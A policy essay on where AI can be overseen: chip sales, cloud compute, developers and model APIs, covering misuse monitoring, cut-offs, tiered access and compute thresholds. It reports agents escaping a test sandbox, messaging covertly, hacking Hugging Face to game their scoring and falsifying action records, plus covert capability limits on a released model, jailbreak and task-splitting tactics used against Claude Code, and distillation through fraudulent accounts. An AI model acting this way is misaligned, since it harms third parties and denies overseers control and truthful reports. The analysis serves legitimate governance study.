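Amodei argues for voluntary steps on the grounds that rivals copy them. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and says those companies then became more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, and if so, copying them wouldn't be enough. Amodei's essay also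 proposes principles for legislation, and he writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

Confidentiality will be a problem with any outsider, who could leak whatever they are allowed to see. The UN board suggests one technical remedy, confidential computing, which runs the tests inside sealed hardware. The evaluator and the developer agree on a testing program that both can inspect. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and both see the result but not each other's contribution. That would suit a regulator with secret questions about weapons, but it wouldn't reveal an incident that nobody had thought to test for.

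### What passes through an API

Developers can test what a model is capable of, while API providers can see how people use it. Every request reaches the provider as readable text, because the model couldn't answer it otherwise. The provider has the prompt and the answer, along with the account's name, payment details, internet address and history. When the model works as an agent, the provider can also see many of the steps it takes, such as the commands it tries to run.

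Only developers and model API providers have this view. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may find an intruder on its network, but it can't normally tell from the traffic which model, if any, the intruder was using.

Providers can't review everything by hand, so they use classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests for signs of misuse. Investigators then examine flagged accounts and search for related ones, such as those that share payment details or behave similarly. They look for crime and for customers who collect a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it.

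The best-known case is the campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

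The operators had persuaded the model to help by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Individual requests had not exposed them, but Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually did. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

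Many security specialists doubted that estimate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported skepticism that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic itself said that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly autonomous operation. Anthropic also first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

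Critics also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which other defenders could have checked against their own records. Anthropic didn't publish its evidence for blaming China either.

These doubts are mostly about how much the AI did and who was behind the campaign. They do little to undermine the narrower claim that Anthropic found hostile accounts and shut them down. But only Anthropic has the logs, so an API provider's report of misuse is a self-report with the same weakness as a developer's. The state laws don't help much, because they don't count an espionage campaign as a critical safety incident if it kills nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage.

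Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. Its September 2026 threat report described people using Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, according to Prothom Alo. Such reports can include only the misuse that the provider noticed.

### What monitoring misses and what it costs

Hospitals, banks and law firms often have good reasons not to let a provider keep their prompts, so providers sell them "zero data retention" contracts, under which the provider normally deletes the text once it has answered. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious in week three can't go back and read the text from weeks one and two. The GTG-1002 case suggests that investigators often need that longer record.

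Resale also splits information between the developer and the reseller. When a company uses Astra through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon runs the model and holds the customer's account. As of 2025, Amazon promised in its documentation that it wouldn't pass customers' prompts to the firms that made the models, and that it would check for abuse automatically. The developer knows the model best but may never see how these customers use it. An attacker banned from the developer's own API could also try again through a marketplace, where the reseller may not recognize the account.

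Splitting a task across several models works even better. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. In one test, which involved writing insecure code, the combination succeeded more than 40% of the time, while either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The provider of the strong model would have seen only ordinary programming questions. If the weaker model was running on the attacker's own computer, no provider would have seen the rest.

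Providers could see more by keeping and reading more prompts, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Even with a good classifier, strangers would read many of these conversations. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and its classifier catches every malicious account but wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent ones. It would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, ten for every malicious one, and someone would have to read at least part of each.

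Stored prompts can also reach people the user never intended. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in a copyright case. A legal duty to retain prompts for safety would create more records that courts, governments and hackers could obtain.

Anthropic has tried to find patterns without reading individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, describe a system in which a model summarizes each conversation while leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few users, since a very small group could identify someone. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing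 spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts was clear even though no single conversation had broken the rules. Searching this way intrudes less on users' privacy, though Anthropic still has to examine particular accounts before it can fairly ban anyone. Clio also works only on conversations the provider is allowed to analyze, so it doesn't solve the problem of customers who forbid retention.

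### Quantity without content, content without the rest

A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer does but normally can't see what it is for. An API provider can see what its customers ask for, but only when they use its own models.

GTG-1002 would have been nearly invisible to a cloud provider. The attackers' requests ran on the same chips as everyone else's and used a tiny share of the electricity. At Astra's prices, a campaign of 100,000 requests of the size priced earlier at seven cents each would cost $7,000, while the know-your-customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers concern rentals worth tens of millions of dollars.

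An API provider is just as badly placed to see a new model in training. A company that rents 25,000 chips to train a model it never sells may not send any requests to an API. The cloud provider has the billing records and power readings, but the training data and safety test results stay with the developer and reach a regulator only through a report, an auditor or an employee who decides to talk.

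## Whether access can be refused or withdrawn

Detecting misuse helps only if someone can then stop it. Refusing a new customer does little damage because the customer has not yet built anything on the service, but the firm has to judge the customer from documents while knowing little else about them. If the firm withdraws access later, it can rely on evidence of what the customer did, as when Anthropic banned the GTG-1002 accounts. But by then the customer has already used the service, and the firm may not be able to take back what the customer gained.

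### Heim and Egan's comparison

In 2023 the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on whether its export controls should reach companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Heim and Egan (2023) replied that December, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that renting allows much more precise rules than selling does. Infrastructure as a service means renting out computing power. They asked four questions about sold chips and rented compute but did not rate model APIs, so the last column below extends their questions to model APIs.

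| | Sold chips | Rented compute | Model APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access? | Control over the first export, none over resale | Yes, if the provider checks who its users are | Yes, with the same condition |
| Who uses it? | Control over the first buyer only | Possible, with identity checks | Possible, with identity checks |
| What do they use it for? | No control | Partial: the provider sees how much they use | The provider can read each request and block it |
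| Can the rules change later? | No | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time, even for a single function |

The entries for sold chips still hold, because punishing a forbidden resale does not bring the chips back. Heim and Egan point out that authorities can punish the people responsible if they discover the resale, and fear of punishment may prevent some resales. After a sale, the seller can only refuse further orders, which matters more as the sold chips fall behind newer ones.

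Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it is "highly feasible" for cloud providers to cut off a customer's account, and that providers already do this. Cutting off a particular model is harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model is running. If a regulator bans one model and a customer runs it alongside ten harmless ones, the cloud provider can close the whole account or ask the customer to remove the banned model. A model API provider can stop offering that model.

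A cloud provider can also restrict a customer without closing its account. Heim and colleagues list options such as slowing the customer's work, giving the customer fewer chips or pausing a suspicious job while staff investigate. A provider could also refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Under Heim and Egan's proposal, a customer that reached the compute threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

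The entry on countries described what cloud providers could do, not what the law then required. Instead of a blanket ban on renting to China, Heim and Egan wanted providers to refuse large amounts of compute only to organizations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that face trade restrictions. One of their reasons was that the government could quickly shut off access for a whole country if a new generation of models turned out to be dangerous, so it could wait for evidence before acting.

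### What the customer keeps

That argument for waiting is weaker than it looks. By Heim and Egan's figures, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 48,000 H100 chips for 60 days at 40% utilization. If the government decides on day 70 that the customer is dangerous, the provider can switch off the chips, but the customer may already have copied the finished weights. Even if the government decides on day 30, the customer would probably have a half-trained model, because developers save weights regularly in case a machine fails. It could finish the training elsewhere if it found enough chips.

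Waiting makes more sense for a customer that needs compute continuously. If a company that serves a model to millions of people is cut off, its service stops until it finds a great many chips elsewhere. A small group that wants the model for its own use may need only a few dozen chips. So the threat of withdrawal is weakest against a customer that wants to train one dangerous model and use it quietly.

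An API customer loses the model the moment the provider closes the account, but it keeps the answers. A program that the model wrote goes on working, and a list of software flaws is as useful to a hacker the day after a ban as it was the day before. (A developer that publishes its weights has no access left to withdraw.)

Answers can also become training material for another model, which AI developers call distillation. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Closing the accounts stops the collection, but the answers already collected stay in the other company's training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and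 preventing distillation attacks* describes catching MiniMax before it released the model it was training. It also reports that when Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so at least some of MiniMax's accounts were evidently still working. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors.

### Microsoft's two cut-offs

Microsoft, a cloud provider, withdrew customers' access in two well-documented cases in 2025. Neither was about training AI, but they show what happens when a large provider shuts out a large customer.

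Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India and is backed in part by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. According to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and had locked the company out of its own data and tools. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored all services, including email, just before the hearing, and the court closed the case in Nayara's favor (Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara*, 2025). The episode lasted less than two weeks.

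The refinery cut its output that month, but the suspension doesn't seem to have been the reason. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

The other customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On September 25, Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

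Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's files. In its own financial records, internal documents and messages, it found evidence about the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining. A cloud provider can easily withdraw access, but in this case Microsoft learned from the newspaper's reporting that it had reason to do so.

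The cut-off also came seven weeks after the article. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints the *Guardian*'s report, says that the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Unnamed Israeli officials later claimed that the unit had backed up its data and that its operations were unharmed. They had a motive to say so, but the early move makes the claim about the data believable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A customer that can move an archive 4,000 times that size can copy out a model if it sees a cut-off coming.

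### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) prohibits this. It bars any organization controlled by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates, including any that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. A Singaporean firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese company is therefore barred from using Claude, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

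Anthropic barred China-controlled companies on the grounds that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers would prefer. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions and described the rule as the first public one of its kind by a major US AI company. The rule is hard to enforce because an account does not show who owns the customer. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that some of the barred companies still gained access through intermediaries.

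### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

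Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address may suggest which country someone is in, but not their nationality. So Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. but was unavailable at 9:59, about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

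The government let a set of US organizations regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. No government could have done the same with chips that a company had already sold. The order was also much less selective in practice than as written, because the law depended on a fact about users that the provider had never collected.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including weaker models already on sale. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless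 programming requests more often.

The order led to a fix, but the fix probably did not require withdrawing the whole model from everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and the company has a clear interest in making the jailbreak look trivial.

### Tiered access

A provider that can read requests can refuse some uses of a model and allow the rest. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of tiered access, in which the public gets a restricted version and approved customers get a less restricted one. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

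OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a program the company announced in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wanted to give more access to customers it had reason to trust, because the same abilities help people who defend software and those who attack it.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning among other things that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI said a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber functions first, and that it would later widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them.

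Tiered access avoids much of the trouble with withdrawal, because a company that never had a function can't come to depend on it. It also lets a provider start with a few customers and add more as it learns. But an outsider who doesn't know which organizations have access can't tell whether OpenAI chose them for their security or for their commercial value. A hospital whose defenders need the tools may not know how to get access.

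Tiers can also be secret. The day after Fable 5's launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic was reversing unannounced limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may not notice and may blame their own work.

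### Making sold chips revocable

Researchers have proposed building similar controls into the chips themselves. A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away. Manufacturers could also design chips to stop working, or slow down, unless they regularly received a new digital license, so that a seller or government could disable smuggled chips by refusing to renew theirs. Heim and Egan mention such mechanisms as a possible answer to the weaknesses of selling chips, but manufacturers would have to build them in, so the mechanisms would not affect chips already in use. The owner also has physical access to the chip and can spend months looking for a way around the controls,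 whereas a cloud customer never touches the machine. Anyone who stole the key for issuing licenses, or made a serious mistake with it, could shut down many data centers at once. Foreign buyers would also have good reason to prefer a rival chip that can't be disabled remotely.

### The costs of an off switch

A wrongful withdrawal can do much more harm than a wrongful refusal. At the price of $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023, 48,000 chips cost $240,000 an hour, so a mistaken two-day suspension would waste about $11.5 million of computing. A provider that takes one of the smaller steps Heim and colleagues describe, such as stopping a customer from expanding while it investigates, can correct an error with little loss, but one that closes the account can't.

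A customer whose access is cut off also needs somewhere to appeal. Nayara could go to the Delhi High Court, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) quotes the company thanking the court for its "prompt intervention". Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, so the court may have mattered mainly because it set a deadline. Microsoft does business in India and has to take an Indian court seriously. A customer in a country where its provider has no office or assets would have much less leverage.

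In the Fable 5 case, the letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. That is a reasonable request, even from an interested party. Such a process could give the developer written reasons and a review date without delaying an urgent order. Customers were in a worse position than Anthropic because they lost the model under an order that was not addressed to them.

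Customers who have seen models suspended will plan for the next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that depended on the suspended models and prepare to reroute it. This is prudent, but it also means the next cut-off will have less effect, including when the target deserves it.

Foreign governments have the most to lose from a service that another government can switch off. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, sees private providers as a useful check on surveillance when courts defer to the security services. But he warns that if providers commonly cut off access, security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. He suggests that providers publish clear policies on what they will cut off, and that lawmakers consider whether to oversee these decisions. Heim and colleagues similarly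 worry that American cloud providers could lose public-sector customers abroad if oversight rules make them look like an arm of the US government.

Monitoring can cause distrust, as cut-offs can. According to The Decoder, the Chinese technology company Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code after reports that hidden code in the program could flag users in China. An Anthropic employee said the code was an experiment to counter account abuse and distillation, and that the company had since replaced it.

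The power to cut off access loses some of its value each time a supplier uses it, because the customers who most expect to be cut off have the strongest reason to leave. How fast this happens depends on whether they can find another supplier. According to the *Guardian*'s intelligence sources, Unit 8200 planned to move its archive from Microsoft to Amazon, another American company.

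## Acting before a model exists or after its release

A government can act while a developer is still planning a model and ordering chips, or it can wait until someone has used the model to do harm. Waiting gives the government better evidence but fewer ways to respond, because by then the developer may have published the weights or someone may have stolen them. Useful information first becomes available at different times in the four layers, so the choice of layer partly determines how early a government can act.

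### When each layer first knows something

| Stage | First signal | What the firm can do at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip delivery | The chip seller has the order, the buyer's name and the stated destination | Refuse to ship |
| Cluster construction | The cloud provider learns how many linked chips a customer wants to reserve | Ask who the customer is, or refuse the reservation |
| Training | The developer has known since it planned the run; the cloud provider sees hours of use and power draw build up | The developer can stop the run; the cloud provider can pause it or close the account |
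| Testing | Only the developer sees the results | Fix the model, or abandon it |
| Internal use | Only the developer sees what the model does | Restrict the model, or shut it down |
| Release | The developer chooses the date; a separate API provider learns of it when it prepares to sell access | Delay, or offer a restricted version |
| Misuse | The API provider sees the requests, unless the user runs a copy elsewhere | Block requests, close accounts, warn victims |

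A chip can stay in a data center for years and help to train many models, so a chip seller that approves an order is mostly judging work that the customer hasn't planned yet. A developer knows much more about its next model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. For a simple language model, the prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the correction takes about four, so:

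training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A developer that plans to train a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens will need about 6 operations per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do, only those weights count. The cloud provider also receives the chip reservation before training, but it has to guess what the chips are for until its records build up.

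The stages also overlap more than the table shows. Developers test unfinished models. During reinforcement learning, a later part of training, a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights based on how well it did. An unfinished model may therefore be running commands on real machines.

### The case for acting early

Sastry and colleagues want rules on development as well as on deployment, meaning the use of finished models. One reason is that hackers or a disloyal employee could steal the weights of a model that its developer never chose to share. The thieves might be criminals or a foreign state, and neither is likely to worry about a fine. Closing customer accounts does not stop someone from running a stolen copy.

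Training a model is also easier to detect than running one. GPT-4 was trained in the type of large data center that Microsoft has in Iowa, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023. An inspectorate could keep track of 140 sites, but not of every room that might hold the few dozen chips needed to run one copy of a model. Governments already control the inputs to some other dangerous technologies for similar reasons. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates certain ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

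Sastry and colleagues add that a model could cause serious harm while its developer is using it only internally. The danger might even be greater then, since the model may be able to reach the company's private code, including its own weights. This risk was hypothetical when they wrote in 2024.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and was also involved. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It had switched off its usual safeguards so that they wouldn't keep the test from showing what the models could do.

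OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve properly and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. The agents assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

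METR's investigation was independent only up to a point. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any important removals in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

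Several warnings came before the attack, as OpenAI's technical report shows:

- On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared system asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test. The responders on duty advised that they didn't need to stop it.
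- On July 4, agents' activity crashed the shared system. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7.
- On July 8, agents got onto the internet again. They began taking confidential data from Hugging Face on July 11.

By July 13, agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents three days later.

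A chip seller could not have done anything about this, since OpenAI already had the chips. A cloud provider would have seen chips running training and inference, as they normally do for OpenAI, and a know-your-customer check would have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI.

The model API layer had better tools. OpenAI later ran one of its products' automated reviewers on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another experiment, adding the instructions and software that customers' agents normally run with cut the rate of a model's attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and its researchers knew what they were looking for. In any case, the safeguards protect a service for customers, which the agents in the test weren't using.

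A check before release would also have missed the main model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it hadn't specified, but blocking releases doesn't stop a model that nobody plans to release.

That leaves the developer, which had useful signals in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others, partly because the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The company didn't stop all training and use of the main research model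 until July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family.

Regulators could have required a developer to stop any test in which agents escape their isolation, and to report the escape. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks it takes. An outside evaluator working inside OpenAI might have raised the alarm in May, though OpenAI's own staff saw the messages then and didn't understand what they meant.

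California's law may not have required a report even after the attack. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI says there was little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

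### The case for waiting

Many harms depend on what someone does with a model. The same model can write a polite reminder about an unpaid bill or a fraudulent one, and no test before release will show which one a particular customer wants. A law against fraud punishes only the customer who commits it. Heim and Koessler support early oversight, but they accept that much of AI law should focus on how models are used. They say that rules against discrimination should apply where an employer or school uses a model, and that criminal law and lawsuits over harm shouldn't depend on how much compute went into training.

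Rules applied before a model exists also restrict harmless projects, and these mistakes are hard to discover. If a regulator blocks a harmless model, nobody learns what it would have done, whereas damage from a dangerous model may reveal that allowing it was a mistake. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose using controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, and they want governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

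A regulator that follows this advice still has to decide which projects could be that dangerous, before there is a model to test. Most laws so far do this with a compute threshold.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Telling the government about training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
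| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Disclosure duties, most of them only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | California's is in force; the others start in January 2027 |

The EU's threshold is the lowest that applies to all kinds of large models, but it creates only a presumption, which developers can contest. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act also allows classification on other grounds, such as benchmark results, so a model under 10^25 isn't necessarily exempt.

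Some of these duties start before training ends. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. California's law covers a developer once it has begun training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Neither law requires the developer to get permission to continue training.

### Does compute predict danger?

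Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When she wrote, no model in public use had reached the US executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the order was aimed at dangers expected from larger models. Hooker thinks people are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She also argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

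Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary for policymakers, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways of choosing which models to examine. It also warns that thresholds could draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

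Heim and Koessler agree with more of this than their reply might suggest. They call compute a "very crude proxy" because it is linked to risk through three imperfect correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. If, hypothetically, each correlation were 0.8 and the quantities had no other connection, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. That might be good enough for deciding which models to examine, but it would be a poor basis for banning them.

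Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should only identify which developers must report their plans and test their models. The tests should then determine what precautions each model needs. Other measures, such as benchmark results and user numbers, are better guides to danger but come too late, because a model can't be benchmarked before it exists or have its users counted before it is released. They compare this approach to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level and go into detail only if it is. They say that Hooker misrepresents the existing rules, most of which already used thresholds in this way.

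*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that it matters what a threshold triggers. If the only duty is to register a model with the government, mistakenly including a harmless one creates some paperwork for its developer. Restrictions on deployment need much more careful justification.

This seems a good answer to Hooker on notification. The paperwork also falls mostly on rich companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and they note that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate has continued, the chips for the same run cost about $35 million in 2026. Hooker's other complaint, that the thresholds would soon be out of date, has held up better.

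### How the thresholds have aged

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, found that GPT-5 had probably used less. OpenAI seems to have got better results by using more compute for post-training, the later stages of training, on a smaller model than by making the initial run bigger. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

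The result also weakens Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only the compute used in the initial training run, called pre-training. They reasoned that later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of. They also cited estimates that post-training changes could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Under their rule, a developer that shifted compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning could build a stronger model while reporting less compute. California counts both, along with the developer's later modifications, which now looks like the better choice.

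But total training compute leaves out the compute used to run the model. A model can produce better results with the same weights if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. This is called inference scaling. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that it threatens the whole approach, because a model trained below a threshold might become as powerful in use as models trained above it.

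Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute without much more research. But fixing the law would be awkward, because a threshold that included inference would depend partly on how someone used the model. The same weights could be under the limit in a customer-service chatbot and over it in a research lab. Ord suggests that regulators might keep thresholds useful by adding a lower one for some systems alongside the existing 10^26.

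The Hugging Face breach provides some evidence for his concern. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning during the test, some far beyond what its products allow, and agents with more reasoning were more likely to find and use the message board. A count of training operations would not have shown this difference, because each model's training compute was the same at every setting. The company running the model sets the limits on reasoning, so inference scaling is easier to oversee at the API layer, or inside the developer, than by counting training compute.

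*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats inference scaling and distillation as two of several ways around a compute threshold. Distillation can give a small model abilities similar to a larger one's with much less compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations and 81 will have passed 10^26. Raising the threshold would reduce the work for regulators but exclude more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the opposite.

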